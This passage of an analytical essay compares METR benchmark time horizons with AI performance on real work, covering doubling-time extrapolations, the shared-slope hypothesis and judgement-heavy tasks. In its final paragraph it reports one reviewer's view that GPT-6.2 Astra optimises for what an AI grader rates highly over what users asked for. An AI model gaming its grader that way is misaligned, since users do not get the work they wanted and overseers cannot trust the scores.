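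Naam had expected some gap because METR's human testers were new to the code they worked on, and he cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. He argues that the gap is much larger than that and growing. He writes that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, used Naam's argument against a critic who had extrapolated very short timelines from METR's chart and the ECI.

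Naam's adjustment favors AI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures the model didn't cause, since researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The size of the allowance matters a lot at 80%. In the two-point calculation above, the October horizon was 16 minutes with no allowance. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon for the rest would be 26 minutes, and if a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. Whether to make the allowance depends on the question being asked. Ambiguity is a flaw in a benchmark, but ambiguous requests are normal in a job, where a good colleague would ask for clarification.

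METR and OpenAI may also define task length differently. METR's times are for people new to the code, while OpenAI's are estimates of how long a human would need. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the company's code, adjusting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold; otherwise, the whole gap remains.

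Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. At 40 hours, that is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from the rough calculation for OpenAI. The gap is larger at 80% success than it would be at 50%, partly because real requests are so varied. When agents succeed at 79% of one kind of work and 25% of another, tasks of every length include some that they nearly always fail, so the average reaches 80% only for very short tasks.

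None of this closes the gap entirely unless several of the corrections are near their upper limits at once. METR's human reviews and messiness ratings also give reason to expect a large difference in level.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. Four months is barely longer than one doubling time at METR's recent rate, so the trend implies only about a 2.2-fold rise between June and October. A shift in the tasks that researchers delegate could hide much of a rise that small. In the rough calculation from March to October, growth at METR's rate would have been 3.9-fold, so the gap grew by a factor of 1.5 at 50% and 3 at 80%. Both figures support Naam's view that the gap is widening, but the first implies a slight widening and the second a severe one.

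### The shared-slope reply

The main reply to arguments like Naam's draws on an idea from Joel Becker, who posts as joelbkr and does not mention Naam. Becker suggests that AI's level differs greatly between kinds of work but that its rate of improvement is similar in all of them, with a doubling time of three to seven months. On this view, AI is about as good at messy research now as it was at benchmark tasks a year or two ago, and it will reach today's benchmark level in another year or two.

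If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work stays 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam grants that exponential growth quickly covers large gaps, since even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. But if real work improves more slowly, the delay is longer from the start and keeps growing. The table assumes a 33-fold gap today and a benchmark that continues to double every 3.6 months.

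| Doubling time in real work | Delay for the level the benchmark has reached today | Delay for the level it reaches in one year | Delay for the level it reaches in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 25 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 47 months | 58 months |
| 19 months | 8 years | 12 years | 17 years |

The second and fourth rows use the two growth rates from the rough calculation for OpenAI. A forecaster who accepts the first row can get dates for real work by adding a year and a half to the dates on METR's chart. If the last row is right, the chart is almost useless for predicting those dates, even though the gap today is the same.

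The main evidence for a shared slope is Kwa and Vincent Cheng's finding that time horizons grew at much the same rate in several fields. The messier tasks in METR's original suite showed a similar pattern. But these are all tasks that someone could turn into a benchmark. Tesla's self-driving software, which falls outside that group, was an exception. Kwa and Cheng found that it was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Driving involves other people, and a single mistake can have serious consequences. These are two of the features that METR's tasks mostly lack.

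Becker calls the hypothesis a helpful starting place but does not think it is literally true. If he is right that METR's tasks increasingly resemble training tasks, the slope is not shared, at least since 2024. A forecaster could still apply the shared slope to progress from pretraining and attribute the extra speed in coding to company spending. The first row of the table would then be too optimistic for most other work until companies spent as much on it.

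More months of company data would test the hypothesis better than more benchmarks. OpenAI or Google would need to track a fixed sample of task types, so that changes in delegation did not affect the result, and publish success rates for both short and long tasks. Naam asks Anthropic to release comparable data. He notes that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, although it predicts that AI will soon double its pace of progress.

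### Work that needs judgement

Some work is hard to place on a time axis because the difficulty is knowing what a good result would be. METR included two tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. They did worse than humans, according to a Newsroom America report citing an article in MIT Technology Review.

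Models may lag here partly because reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks understanding why will take much more work.

METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, but the results do not show that judgement has stopped improving. A doubling time cannot be calculated from a verdict of this sort. Nobody knows whether a useful design is six months of progress away or ten years, so the shared-slope hypothesis cannot be applied to these tasks until there is a scale for measuring them.

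*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a harsher result from a test of complete research projects. Agents were given the main questions of two AI papers that had not yet come out, so no model could have seen the answers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both unambiguously. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and reviewers who have already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer. However, the test included work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing which hypothesis to test and when to abandon it.

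OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor, but it may be shifting. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea and the models with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas to people. One person was confident of having better judgement than the agents but had no confidence that this would last.

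In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. It is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one writer's assessment, based partly on other users' reactions, but a benchmark with complete instructions and automatic scoring would probably miss such a fault.
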